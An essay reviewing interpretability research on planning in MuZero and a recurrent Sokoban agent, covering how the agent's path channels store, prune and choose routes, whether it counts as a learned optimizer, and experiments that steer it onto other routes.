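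In the Sokoban example, suppose *x* is the position with a box stuck top-left and *y* is the one with a box stuck bottom-right. The old objective gives *v*(*x*) = *v*(*y*) = 0. If a push leads to *x* but the model predicts *y*, the update is the same as with the correct prediction, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. If we add a function *w* for the new objective, with *w*(*x*) = 1 and *w*(*y*) = 0, the model's update is wrong by γ.

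Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models can only shrink as we add policies and functions, until only the true model is left, and they give a bound on how quickly this happens. For the corridor of eleven squares with two actions, a transition model has 220 free dimensions. Requiring correct updates for two independent policies and five independent functions leaves up to 11 × (22 − 2 × 5) = 132 of them undetermined. Determining the model completely takes eleven independent functions.

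So a model trained for one objective may have many errors that only another objective would expose. Closely related objectives are an exception. If a model has the rewards right and gives correct updates for several functions, it also gives correct updates for any weighted sum of them. An agent whose model was accurate for both finishing quickly and keeping boxes away from walls could weight the two goals differently without learning new transitions.

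Grimm and colleagues presented value equivalence as an advantage, because a model that ignores irrelevant detail can be smaller and easier to learn. Their results describe the errors a model is allowed to make, but a trained model may not make them. MuZero, for example, might learn to keep track of the whole chess board because that is the easiest way to predict values.

### Planning away from familiar behaviour

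He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate MuZero's learned model is. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Because they had the true simulators, they could compare the total reward that any sequence of actions earned with the total the model predicted.

The model was very accurate over short horizons for the agent's own behaviour, but its errors grew as the horizon lengthened to five or ten steps. He et al. then examined every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became more predictable and gave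 the model less variety to learn from.

He and colleagues also tested whether the model alone was enough for planning. They replaced the learned prior with a uniform one and the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator. Restoring the learned prior improved the results. The prior directs the search towards good moves, and they found that it also keeps the search to sequences where the model is accurate.

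This makes retargeting harder than it is in AlphaZero. The old prior steers the search away from any unusual actions that a new objective requires, but without it the search reaches sequences where the learned transitions are unreliable. A new prior trained for the new objective would cause the same problem unless the transition model was retrained along with it.

In an apparent conflict with this, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero's perfect model in Go even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, though it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. But those searches used MuZero's own prior and the objective it had trained on, so they stayed among the moves that the model had learned best. Go may also require a more complete model than Lunar Lander does, since a single stone can decide a game.

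He et al. changed the policy but kept the reward, so their experiment doesn't directly test a new objective. A direct test would freeze MuZero's transition function, train a new reward predictor, value function and prior for another goal in the same game, and compare the result with an agent that plans for that goal using the true rules. Any gap that remained after enough training would come from what the old objective had left out of the model. The model could be missing information, as with the lost Sokoban levels, or it could have had too little practice with unfamiliar actions. Training a second model on random play with the original reward, then freezing it, would help to separate these causes, because that model would have practised the actions but the reward still wouldn't have trained it to represent the missing information.

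## How the Sokoban agent stores and builds its plans

Unlike MuZero, the DRC agent was not given a tree search or a network for predicting where each action leads. Its training was model-free, meaning it adjusted the whole network towards choosing better moves and set no part aside for predicting the board or comparing plans. Researchers therefore had to look for any planning in the agent's activations and weights. They have now traced enough of the planning to ask which parts of it depend on the goal.

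### The agent and its training

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before every move. These layers are convolutional: they apply the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square of the level, so a square's new value depends mainly on that square and its neighbours. The agent chooses a move in four steps:

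1. An encoder turns the picture of the level, a 10 × 10 grid with one coloured pixel per square, into 32 grids of numbers.
2. Three ConvLSTM layers, which are convolutional layers with a memory, process these grids in turn. Each layer has a hidden state with 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square.
3. The network runs the same three layers twice more, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. Each run is a "tick".
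4. A final block reads the 3,200 numbers in the top layer's hidden state. It outputs a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the total future reward.

The hidden states carry over to the next move.

For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the DRC(3,3) network that the same group later analysed. It has 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the final block. They trained it for two billion steps on 900,000 levels, using the rewards given earlier, including the penalty of 0.1 per step. Guez and colleagues had used a penalty of only 0.01. Training also discounted future rewards by 3% per step, so the +10 for solving a level counts as about 4.0 when it is 30 steps away and about 3.0 at 40 steps. Both the step penalty and the discount favour short solutions.

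The reward estimate helped to train the policy. After the agent took action *a*, training changed the weights in proportion to (*g* − *v*) ∇ log π(*a*), where *g* is the total reward that followed, *v* is the estimate, and π(*a*) is the probability the agent gave to that action. A move that led to a reward of 5 when the estimate was 3 became more likely, and one that led to a reward of 1 became less likely. During play, the agent picks its move from the policy output alone, so replacing the estimate would leave its moves unchanged, as with Leela's value head.

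### Early evidence from behaviour

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by the agent's behavior rather than its internal workings. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future positions. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten moves at the start. A simpler recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve with the extra time.

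The later network behaves similarly. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six of these "thinking steps" raised its solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. In levels it could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. So the extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes that make the level unsolvable.

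The agent also sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early cycles, which suggests that most of them serve to gain time for computation.

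This evidence doesn't show what the agent computes while it waits. It might need the extra ticks just to spread information about distant walls across the grid. The thinking time a level requires doesn't correlate with the number of positions A\* expands to solve it, so the agent probably isn't examining positions one at a time as A\* does.

### Reading plans with probes

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) agent that they had trained separately, for 250 million steps. They expected a planner in Sokoban to store its plan square by square, because what happens on a square depends only on the squares around it. They therefore trained probes for two properties of each square:

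- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one.

Each can take five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could label a square only after watching the rest of the level.

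The smallest probes take as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. They choose among five answers, so they have 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle independently. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the level alone. They scored both with macro F1, which gives each of the five answers equal weight, because a probe could otherwise get high accuracy by always answering "never". The probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than those trained on the picture at all three layers. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the picture probes a lot but hardly helped the agent probes, so the agent apparently stores information about a square's future at that square.

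The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is occasionally missing. The routes also improve with more computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later behaviour better over those ticks. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time around when the probes began to work well. This is weaker evidence because many abilities improve together early in training.

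In individual levels, Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often for several boxes at once. They concluded that the process resembles parallel bidirectional search. Working from both ends suits a network that can extend a route by only one square at a time, because a 12-square route then takes 6 steps instead of 12. But they based their conclusion on examples, and a probe can't show which weights make a route grow.

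In the 2024 network, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. But such probes are trained to predict the moves the agent eventually made, so they mostly recover plans it has already settled on. Separating search from evaluation requires knowing how the agent arrived at those plans.

### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues then showed that the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand and found that many are path channels, each of which marks the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. If a box will go down two squares and then right two squares, a box-down channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a box-right channel on the next two.

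| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

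The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Many of their patterns are offset by a square or so from the part of the level they refer to, and some channels use negative numbers where others use positive ones, so the researchers had to correct for both.

To check their labels, they tried to predict each channel's activations from features of the current board and of the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when they used the current board alone. For entity channels, the correlations were 0.77 with future moves and 0.71 without, as we would expect if those channels mainly record where things are now. A correlation of 0.66 still leaves a good deal unexplained, partly because path channels also hold routes that the agent considers and then drops, which don't appear in a record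 of its actual moves.

### How a layer updates its channels

A ConvLSTM layer computes each new activation from four intermediate values, called gates. Each gate is a weighted sum of the encoder's output, another layer's hidden state and the layer's own previous hidden state, taken from a 3 × 3 patch of squares. The layer then squashes *i* and *o* to between −1 and 1, and *f* and *j* to between 0 and 1. It has an internal memory *c*, the cell state, and updates it and the hidden state *h* as follows:

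*c* = *f* · *c*(old) + *i* · *j*

*h* = *o* · tanh(*c*)

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which parts matter by replacing them with their averages. Doing this to the old cell state lowered the agent's performance by 21.3%, and doing it to *f* lowered it by only 2.7%. Doing it to *i*, *j* or *o* left the agent unable to solve any level. They therefore simplified the update to

*h* ≈ *o* · tanh(μ + *i* · *j*),

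where μ is a constant that stands in for the old memory.

Suppose μ = 0, *i* = 0.8, *j* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.9. Then *h* = 0.9 × tanh(0.72) ≈ 0.56, a clear mark on the square. If *j* falls to 0.1 while *i* and *o* stay the same, *h* drops to about 0.07 and the mark almost disappears. Other channels can therefore suppress a mark by pushing *j* towards zero.

The 21.3% loss means the simplified equation leaves out something the agent uses in a fair number of levels. But the equation still shows where to look for how the plan grows. The previous plan affects the new one mainly through the previous hidden state, which enters the gates through kernels that researchers can read directly.

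### How a path grows

The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights with a gate's to get a single 9 × 9 kernel that maps the image of the level to a path channel. Many of these kernels respond to the colours of boxes, targets and the agent. In a typical box-right channel, they activate a few squares running right from a box and a few leading to a target from the left. The network therefore starts with short segments at both ends of a possible route.

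Extension kernels then lengthen the segments. In the box-right channel, a forward kernel activates the square to the right of an active square, where a box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, from which a push would bring the box to the active square. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-down to box-right. They have smaller weights than the forward and backward kernels, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

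The encoder and the entity channels add negative values to the path channels at walls and other boundaries, which stops the kernels from extending a path through them. Similar signals stop a path from extending forward past its target or backward past its box.

In the idealised example below, a box starts on the top-left square and has to reach the target T. Walls are #, empty squares are dots, and arrows are marks in the box-down and box-right channels. The agent can reach every square it needs to push from.

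```
Start        1 extension    2 extensions

↓ # # #      ↓ # # #        ↓ # # #
. # # #      ↓ # # #        ↓ # # #
. . → T      . → → T        → → → T
```

The encoder first marks a push down from the box's square and a push right from the square beside the target. The first extension adds a push down from the square below the box and a push right from one square further from the target. In the second extension, the forward kernel would mark a push down in the bottom-left corner, but the wall below that square produces a negative signal that cancels it. The backward kernel marks a push right there instead, and a turn kernel coming from the box's side supports the same mark. This joins the two segments and completes the five-push route after only two extensions.

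Each convolution can move a mark by only one square, which helps explain why thinking time is useful. The network speeds this up by keeping several channels for each direction in different layers, so a path can grow more than once per tick. In one 20 × 20 level, it extended paths 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. It also has to prune segments that fail and choose between those that compete, using some of the same kernels.

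The extension kernels and the signals at walls form part of a learned transition model. They encode that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push unless a wall blocks it. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next position, whereas MuZero is trained to predict future rewards and values. The model describes only the movement of one box across one boundary between squares, not changes to the whole board.

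The clear forward and backward patterns appear when the researchers average many kernels. Most of the individual box-down kernels they show do not match the ideal pattern, although many are shifted versions of it or include an extra square or two. The average could therefore hide some specialised behaviour, including behaviour that depends on where the targets are.

### From box routes to the agent's moves

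Besides a route for the box, the agent needs a path to the side it must push from. To mark where the agent must stand to push a box down, for example, the network copies the marks from a box-down channel into an agent-down channel and shifts them up one square. Agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which join the agent's current position to the place where pushing starts. These paths have stopping signals at the agent and at the boxes.

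Four other channels, one for each direction, pick out the agent's next move from this longer path. Another four spread the result across the whole grid, and the final block uses it to output the move. When the agent moves, the encoder detects its new position and sends the path channels a signal of the opposite sign, which deletes the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

The walking paths end wherever a box route begins, and that square differs between boxes and levels. The same kernels plan all of these walks, so the network does seem to contain a small reusable planner that takes its destination as an input. This is some support for Wentworth's prediction, based on the argument from recursion, that one routine would serve many subgoals. It doesn't follow that the box planner is equally flexible, since its destinations during training were always targets.

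### When two boxes use the same square

Box-push directions for each square can't represent every plan. Suppose one box has to go right from a square now, and another has to go down from the same square 20 steps later. If the agent represented both directions equally strongly, it couldn't tell which push comes first.

The network solves this with separate channels for different time horizons. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while long-term channels are best at predicting moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. When a push right on a square is followed later by a push down, a long-term channel stores the push down while the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel by keeping its *j* gate low. Once the box has moved right, the suppression ends, *j* rises, and the push down passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one. Taufeeque and colleagues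 traced this transfer by averaging over squares with this sequence of pushes.

The plan therefore includes some information about order as well as direction. An experimenter who wanted to replace a plan would also have to change the long-term channels, because a push erased only from the short-term channels could come back several moves later.

### How well the account holds up

If the path channels really store the plan, removing what they have stored should damage the agent's play more than doing the same to other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous values of chosen channels to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current picture and the remaining channels. This removes long-term information but keeps whatever the network can work out again immediately. The solve rate on medium levels fell by:

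- 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels;
- 41.3% for a random selection of 37 path channels;
- 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

The most useful comparison is between equal numbers of channels, and it strongly supports the claim that path channels carry most of the stored plan. Editing the channels can also change the agent's moves in the way we would expect from their labels. But zeroing a channel, like patching it, affects everything the channel holds, so we can't use this test to determine whether a route and its evaluation are separable.

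The researchers also checked four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random weights. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 movement and next-action channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had short-term and long-term channels, and their averaged extension kernels had the same forward and backward pattern. The automatic labels matched the hand-made ones only moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels, so the exact counts aren't reliable. Still, the basic design is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A different architecture might not learn it, because a network that applies the same kernels at every square is especially well suited to spreading paths across a grid.

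Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. These 21 are among the 37 channels whose stored state mattered relatively little, so they probably don't contain a second complete plan. They could still hold smaller pieces of information that affect which plan the agent chooses.

More seriously, the account doesn't explain how the agent switches between boxes. The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, moves another, and then returns to the first to save walking. The order matters because a box in the wrong place can block another's route and make the level unsolvable. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Nobody has found what controls these decisions. It may involve evaluation, which experimenters would have to locate before they could replace it.

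### Which parts depend on the goal

The forward and backward kernels look most likely to be free of evaluation, because where a push leads doesn't depend on the goal. The same is true of the signals that stop paths at walls. The kernels that plan the agent's walks should also be useful for any objective that involves pushing boxes, because they take their destinations from the box routes.

Forward segments begin at boxes and would be needed for almost any goal, but backward segments begin at squares that the encoder recognises as targets. An unmarked square along the left wall doesn't have the right colour, so no backward segment would start there. Even if the transition model suited the new objective perfectly, the agent would lack the backward half of its bidirectional search unless an experimenter supplied the missing starting points.

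The signals that stop a path at a target also depend on the goal. Taufeeque and colleagues describe stopping signals in general as part of the transition model, since they keep impossible moves out of the plan. That description fits the signals at walls, but the rules of Sokoban allow the agent to push a box across a target and out the other side. Stopping the path at the target makes sense because the agent earns a reward for leaving the box there. If the goal changed and the new destination lay beyond an old target, this signal could cut the path short.

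Even the extension kernels may partly reflect the reward. After pushing a box down, the agent needs at least two extra steps to walk around it and push it right, which lowers its reward by 0.2. This may be part of why the network prefers straight paths. This preference would probably do little harm under most new objectives, but it means that the kernels' relative strengths encode more than where a push leads.

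The activations are harder to divide than the weights. A backward kernel shifts a mark by one square, and its weights might be the same for any goal, but the mark it shifts began as a signal from a target. The number stored on each square therefore depends on both the movement and where the path came from. In their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues list the plans and the transition model among the things they can identify, along with "sort of a value function", which they also locate in the path channels.

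## How the Sokoban agent judges its plans

The kernels that extend paths would fill a level with routes if nothing stopped them, so the agent also has to drop routes that lead nowhere and choose one when several would work. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how it does both. The agent uses the strength of the marks in the path channels, and they found no separate set of numbers that scores the routes, so storing a route and judging it are largely the same operation.

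### How a dead end erases a route

An extension kernel multiplies the value on one square by a weight and adds the result to the next square along. This works for negative values as well as positive ones. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and a square's other inputs add up to 0.3. If its neighbour holds 0.8, the square gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and joins the route. If its neighbour holds −0.8, the square gets 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and drops out, and it then passes a negative value of its own to the square after it. (The real update also squashes these sums and multiplies the gates together.)

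Negative values at walls and other obstacles can stop a route from growing, and a large one can also spread along the route and delete it. This can happen from either end, because the backward kernel carries negative values from the end of a route towards its start, and the forward kernel carries them in the opposite direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20 × 20 level, where they labelled three squares D1, D2 and D3:

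1. A route grows backwards from the target to D1. From there it can continue up the board, which puts marks in the box-down channel, or turn left, which puts marks in the box-right channel. (A route that grows backwards moves against the pushes it marks.)
2. The kernels favour going straight, so the box-down mark at D1 is stronger. The route continues up to D2, where it meets a wall.
3. At D2 it turns into the box-right channel and grows until it hits another wall at D3.
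4. The *o* gate becomes strongly negative at D3. The forward kernel carries this value back towards D2, and the box-down mark at D1 weakens.
5. The box-right mark at D1 can now grow. The route continues along the other branch and joins the segment coming from the box.

According to the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, the route had run into D3 by step 5, and the agent had found the correct route by step 9. When the researchers forced the negative values near D3 to be positive, the agent never backtracked and drew its route through the wall.

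They then repeated this intervention on transitions from 512 levels, choosing cases where a mark lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive kept the mark from weakening in 85.1% of cases (± 5.0) in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% (± 3.3) in the short-term ones.

The long-term figure is strong evidence that negative values cause the pruning. The short-term figure is harder to interpret, because negative values in those channels also let one direction suppress another and help keep boxes out of deadlocks. Taufeeque and colleagues expect a higher figure if they filter out those cases. They tested only marks with a negative neighbour, so the test doesn't measure what share of all discarded routes the agent removes this way.

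The researchers compare pruning to the way a game-tree search passes bad results back up the tree. But a box can't follow a route through a wall, whatever its destination, whereas losing a queen in chess is possible but bad.

A negative value that signals a deadlock depends on the old objective, unlike one that comes from a wall. If both spread through the same kernels, an experimenter can't tell them apart by the numbers alone. Switching off negative values to remove the old objective would also remove the agent's ability to plan around obstacles.

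### How one route suppresses another

Pruning removes routes that fail, but a level often has several that would work. The agent chooses one through a winner-takes-all competition, in which short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square.

For example, suppose a box-down mark starts at 0.60 and a box-right mark on the same square at 0.55. In each round, each mark grows by half and then loses half of its rival's previous value. After one round they are at 0.625 and 0.525, after two at 0.675 and 0.475, and after four at 0.975 and 0.175. The gap doubles every round, so a small initial lead soon decides the matter. (These numbers are invented, but the agent's marks behave in a similar way.)

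To test how the agent chooses between routes, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. The marks for both routes started at similar strengths, and the slightly stronger route took over within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows that those connections make the agent settle on one route, at least in that level.

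In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues present this competition as the agent's value function. It seems closer to a rule for choosing a route, like AlphaZero's rule of playing the most-visited move. The competition widens any difference in strength between routes but doesn't determine which route starts out stronger. The same rule could serve a new objective if something gave the routes suitable starting strengths.

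The competition is also local. Two routes for one box compete because both begin on its square. Two plans that differ only in which box moves first might contain the same marks, in which case this mechanism couldn't choose between them. Nobody has found a number in the network that rates a complete plan for all four boxes.

### One number for the step and its score

A mark's strength helps determine whether its move stays in the plan, so the agent closely resembles the hypothetical network that stored a route and its score as one number. Weaker marks spread less far, and competing marks displace them more easily, so an experimenter who tries to lower a route's score may erase the route before the score is low enough.

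An experiment with larger levels shows how closely planning and evaluation are connected. On grids much larger than those the agent trained on, its marks for a route fade as the route grows. On a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level, routes got no further than 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved this level and zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. Before this change, it had failed on every zig-zag level larger than 15 × 15.

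But when the researchers used a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop. The agent could no longer backtrack, and the marks on other squares changed chaotically. Changing only how strongly activations spread therefore affected both how far routes could grow and whether the agent could abandon bad ones.

Small changes may still be safe. The competition between routes enlarges small differences, so a slight change on one square could alter which route wins and leave the rest of the plan intact. An experimenter could use this to choose between routes the agent has already found, but it wouldn't give the agent a new standard for judging routes in levels the experimenter hasn't looked at.

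### Why short routes usually win

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent can favor a longer route over a shorter one, even though it receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step. In their test level, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both routes into the agent's starting hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The agent extended both routes to the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger marks and suppressed the shorter one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the shorter one won.

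In the first case the agent discarded the better plan, since six extra pushes reduce the reward by at least 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent favours the valid route that is closer to completion, rather than the shorter one. Usually these are the same route. If a route grows by one square per round at each end, 7 squares take four rounds and 13 take seven, so the shorter route is complete first and can suppress the other before it is finished, even though nothing measures their lengths.

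The evidence for this is fairly thin, because it comes from a single level and from hidden states that the researchers wrote by hand, which the agent might never produce in normal play. Only the number of missing squares changed between the two runs, so the runs show that closeness to completion matters. They don't rule out a weak effect of length, because the longer route also benefited from stronger straight extension. Varying route length and the number of missing squares independently, over many levels, would give a more reliable answer.

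If the conclusion is right, the agent's preference for short routes is difficult to edit. A\* stores the cost of each step as a number, so raising the cost of a muddy square from 1 to 5 would make it take a detour of two extra squares to avoid the mud. The DRC agent seems to have no such number. An experimenter might get a similar result by putting a mild negative value on the muddy square, which would slow down routes that cross it, but this would also change which routes the agent completes in time.

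Favouring whatever finishes first may also help explain why the agent sometimes pushes a box too early. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by researchers at FAR AI, describes the agent as greedy by default and suggests that this can increase its reward because of the step penalty. A rough calculation supports this. Six thinking steps raise the agent's solve rate on medium levels by a relative 6% or so, but a six-step delay reduces the discounted value of all later rewards by about 17%. An agent that always waited would therefore solve more levels but receive less discounted reward. Acting quickly may be a fairly good response to the training reward, even if the agent never represents how much reward it loses by waiting.

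The value head may account for the penalty on each step instead. Taufeeque and colleagues think that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If each active square stands for one remaining step, the estimate for a plan with 40 active squares should be about 2 lower than for a plan with 20, ignoring discounting. Researchers could test this by artificially activating extra squares and checking whether the estimate falls. If the conjecture is correct, plan length affects the estimate only through a plan that the path channels have already formed.

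### From a value function to "similarities"

The first version of the paper had "value function" in its title. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the activations are similar in some ways to a Q function, and they list differences between the two. A Q function, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. The comparison makes sense because the path channels also have a number for each place and direction, and the network selects the direction with the highest number.

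An example makes it less convincing that the marks in a path channel represent *Q*-values. Suppose a box is five pushes from a target in a straight line, with the agent already behind it. Ignoring discounting and the other boxes, the first push has a *Q* of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The next four have values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, because fewer steps remain each time. The marks don't have to rise like this. They spread from both ends of the route, and their strength doesn't seem to include the step penalty.

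A Q function also keeps the values of actions that the agent rejects. A push with a *Q* of 0.45 keeps that value after the agent chooses the push worth 0.5. In the path channels, the competition drives the losing mark towards zero, so a route that lost narrowly can end up with a mark close to that of a route that lost badly. The state in a Q function is also the whole board, so a push that traps a different box would have a low *Q*, but a path-channel mark concerns one box's move from one square and may not reflect that the other box is trapped.

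Even a true Q function would be hard to retarget to a new reward, since each of its values combines where an action leads with how much reward follows. Its definition would still specify what the new values should be. The path channels have no comparable formula, so an experimenter would have to find out which activation strengths make the agent settle on the right routes, and those strengths also depend on the activity on surrounding squares.

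### Whether the agent is a learned optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", or learned optimizer. Researchers at FAR AI had already made this claim in *Pacing Outside the Box*, when most of their evidence was about the agent's behaviour. A commenter asked whether the agent might be using its extra time to extract more complex features from the current position, as a deeper network would, rather than to search. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence strongly suggested search, but that they couldn't rule out "multi-step heuristics".

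Behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. Their definition requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the optimizing and the cap itself runs no optimization algorithm.

The evidence that the agent searches is now quite good. It extends alternative routes, abandons some when they fail, and keeps one of those that remain. The longer-path experiment shows that it can discard the better of two routes, but this doesn't rule out search, since hand-written search programs also make mistakes when they have little time. It is less clear how many alternatives the agent usually considers, because the best demonstrations involve only two routes or one wrong turn.

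*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network that was trained on 9 × 9 mazes and solves a 33 × 33 one. The network appears to spread positive values from the start and the goal, and negative values from the dead ends. Only once all but one of the paths at a junction have filled does it pass on a value, which is positive if any of the filled paths was positive. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two squares, but says its range of goals is very limited. The Sokoban agent has a stronger claim to be searching because it has to decide which of two working paths is better. The maze network never does, since its mazes have only one path between any two squares.

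It is more doubtful that the agent represents its objective explicitly. Some of its entity channels mark the targets, so it does represent where the boxes should go, but its preference for short routes seems to come from how fast routes grow. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system uses in its search from its *behavioural objective*, the one that an observer would infer from its actions. An observer would probably infer that the Sokoban agent aims for short routes, but if Taufeeque and colleagues are right about the longer-path experiment, its search does not use that objective.

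Taufeeque and colleagues accept that the agent's standard differs from its training reward and consider the difference benign. They could argue that the strength of a mark is an explicit score, because the kernels compute it, the competition acts on it, and changing it can change the agent's choice. That is a reasonable use of "score", but a score for each route does not represent what makes a route good. The agent's standard depends on how the encoder responds to targets, the negative values at obstacles, the relative weights of the straight and turn kernels, and the fact that marks move only one square per convolution. Someone could therefore read every mark in the network without finding an objective function to replace.

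This makes the agent a borderline case under the definition, which may not be precise enough to settle it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that in most cases it is very hard to tell whether a network is optimizing for an objective function. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search, through faster heuristic methods, to simple lookup tables. He sees no need to draw a line for safety purposes, because two systems that pursue a bad goal equally well are equally concerning. But the internal algorithm matters a great deal for retargeting, because it determines what an experimenter can change.

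Demski also considers whether a system represents its objective separately from its model of the world and combines the two to plan, which is a more useful criterion here. The DRC agent partly meets it. Its target marks are distinct from the kernels that encode how boxes move, but the path channels then mix the two. An experimenter would therefore be more likely to change the agent's destination by editing the target marks before they enter the path channels than by editing the strengths of finished routes.

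## Attempts to redirect a trained agent to another objective

Besides editing the target marks, researchers have tried several other ways to redirect a trained agent. Many work very reliably, but these interventions change different things, and most do not change the agent's objective.

| What changes | Example in Sokoban | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | The agent steps left instead of up | The plan and the goal |
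| The plan | A box takes a longer way round to its target | The goal |
| The place of the goal | The agent treats four squares along the left wall as targets | The aim of putting boxes on targets |
| The objective itself | The agent uses as few pushes as possible, however far it has to walk | The rules of the game |

We can distinguish a new objective from a moved goal by asking whether redrawing the level would have had the same effect. Drawing the targets along the left wall would send the boxes there, but no arrangement of targets would make the agent limit its pushes regardless of how far it walks. Only a change of objective fully tests separability, because an agent whose search worked for only one objective could still respond well when someone overrode its moves, blocked its route or moved its targets.

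### Overriding the next move

In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the DRC agent's channels on 10,000 single steps of play and counted how often they could make it take a different action.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action (spreads the chosen move across the grid) | 99.7% |
| Grid next action (picks the move out of the plan) | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
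| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

We can learn little about planning from the near-perfect scores for the next-action channels. These channels carry the result of the planning to the output, so editing them changes the agent's next action without changing the objective it plans toward.

The movement channels' scores are more interesting because these channels hold the plan itself. The agent-movement score is low partly because those channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the score also includes steps when it was. All these scores count single actions, so they show that the marks in the path channels influence what the agent does next, but not that it would go on to carry out a whole new plan.

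### Sending the Sokoban agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whole plans on two sets of 200 levels, each made by reflecting and rotating 25 handmade levels. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, which the agent can reach by a short route or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. Without interference, the agent takes the short route in both sets.

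The researchers tried to make the agent take the longer route by adding vectors from their probes to its activations. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the direction they wanted to the first square of the long route, and stopped adding it once the agent or the box had made that move. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They repeated the test with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

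| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut | With random vectors | Box-Shortcut | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

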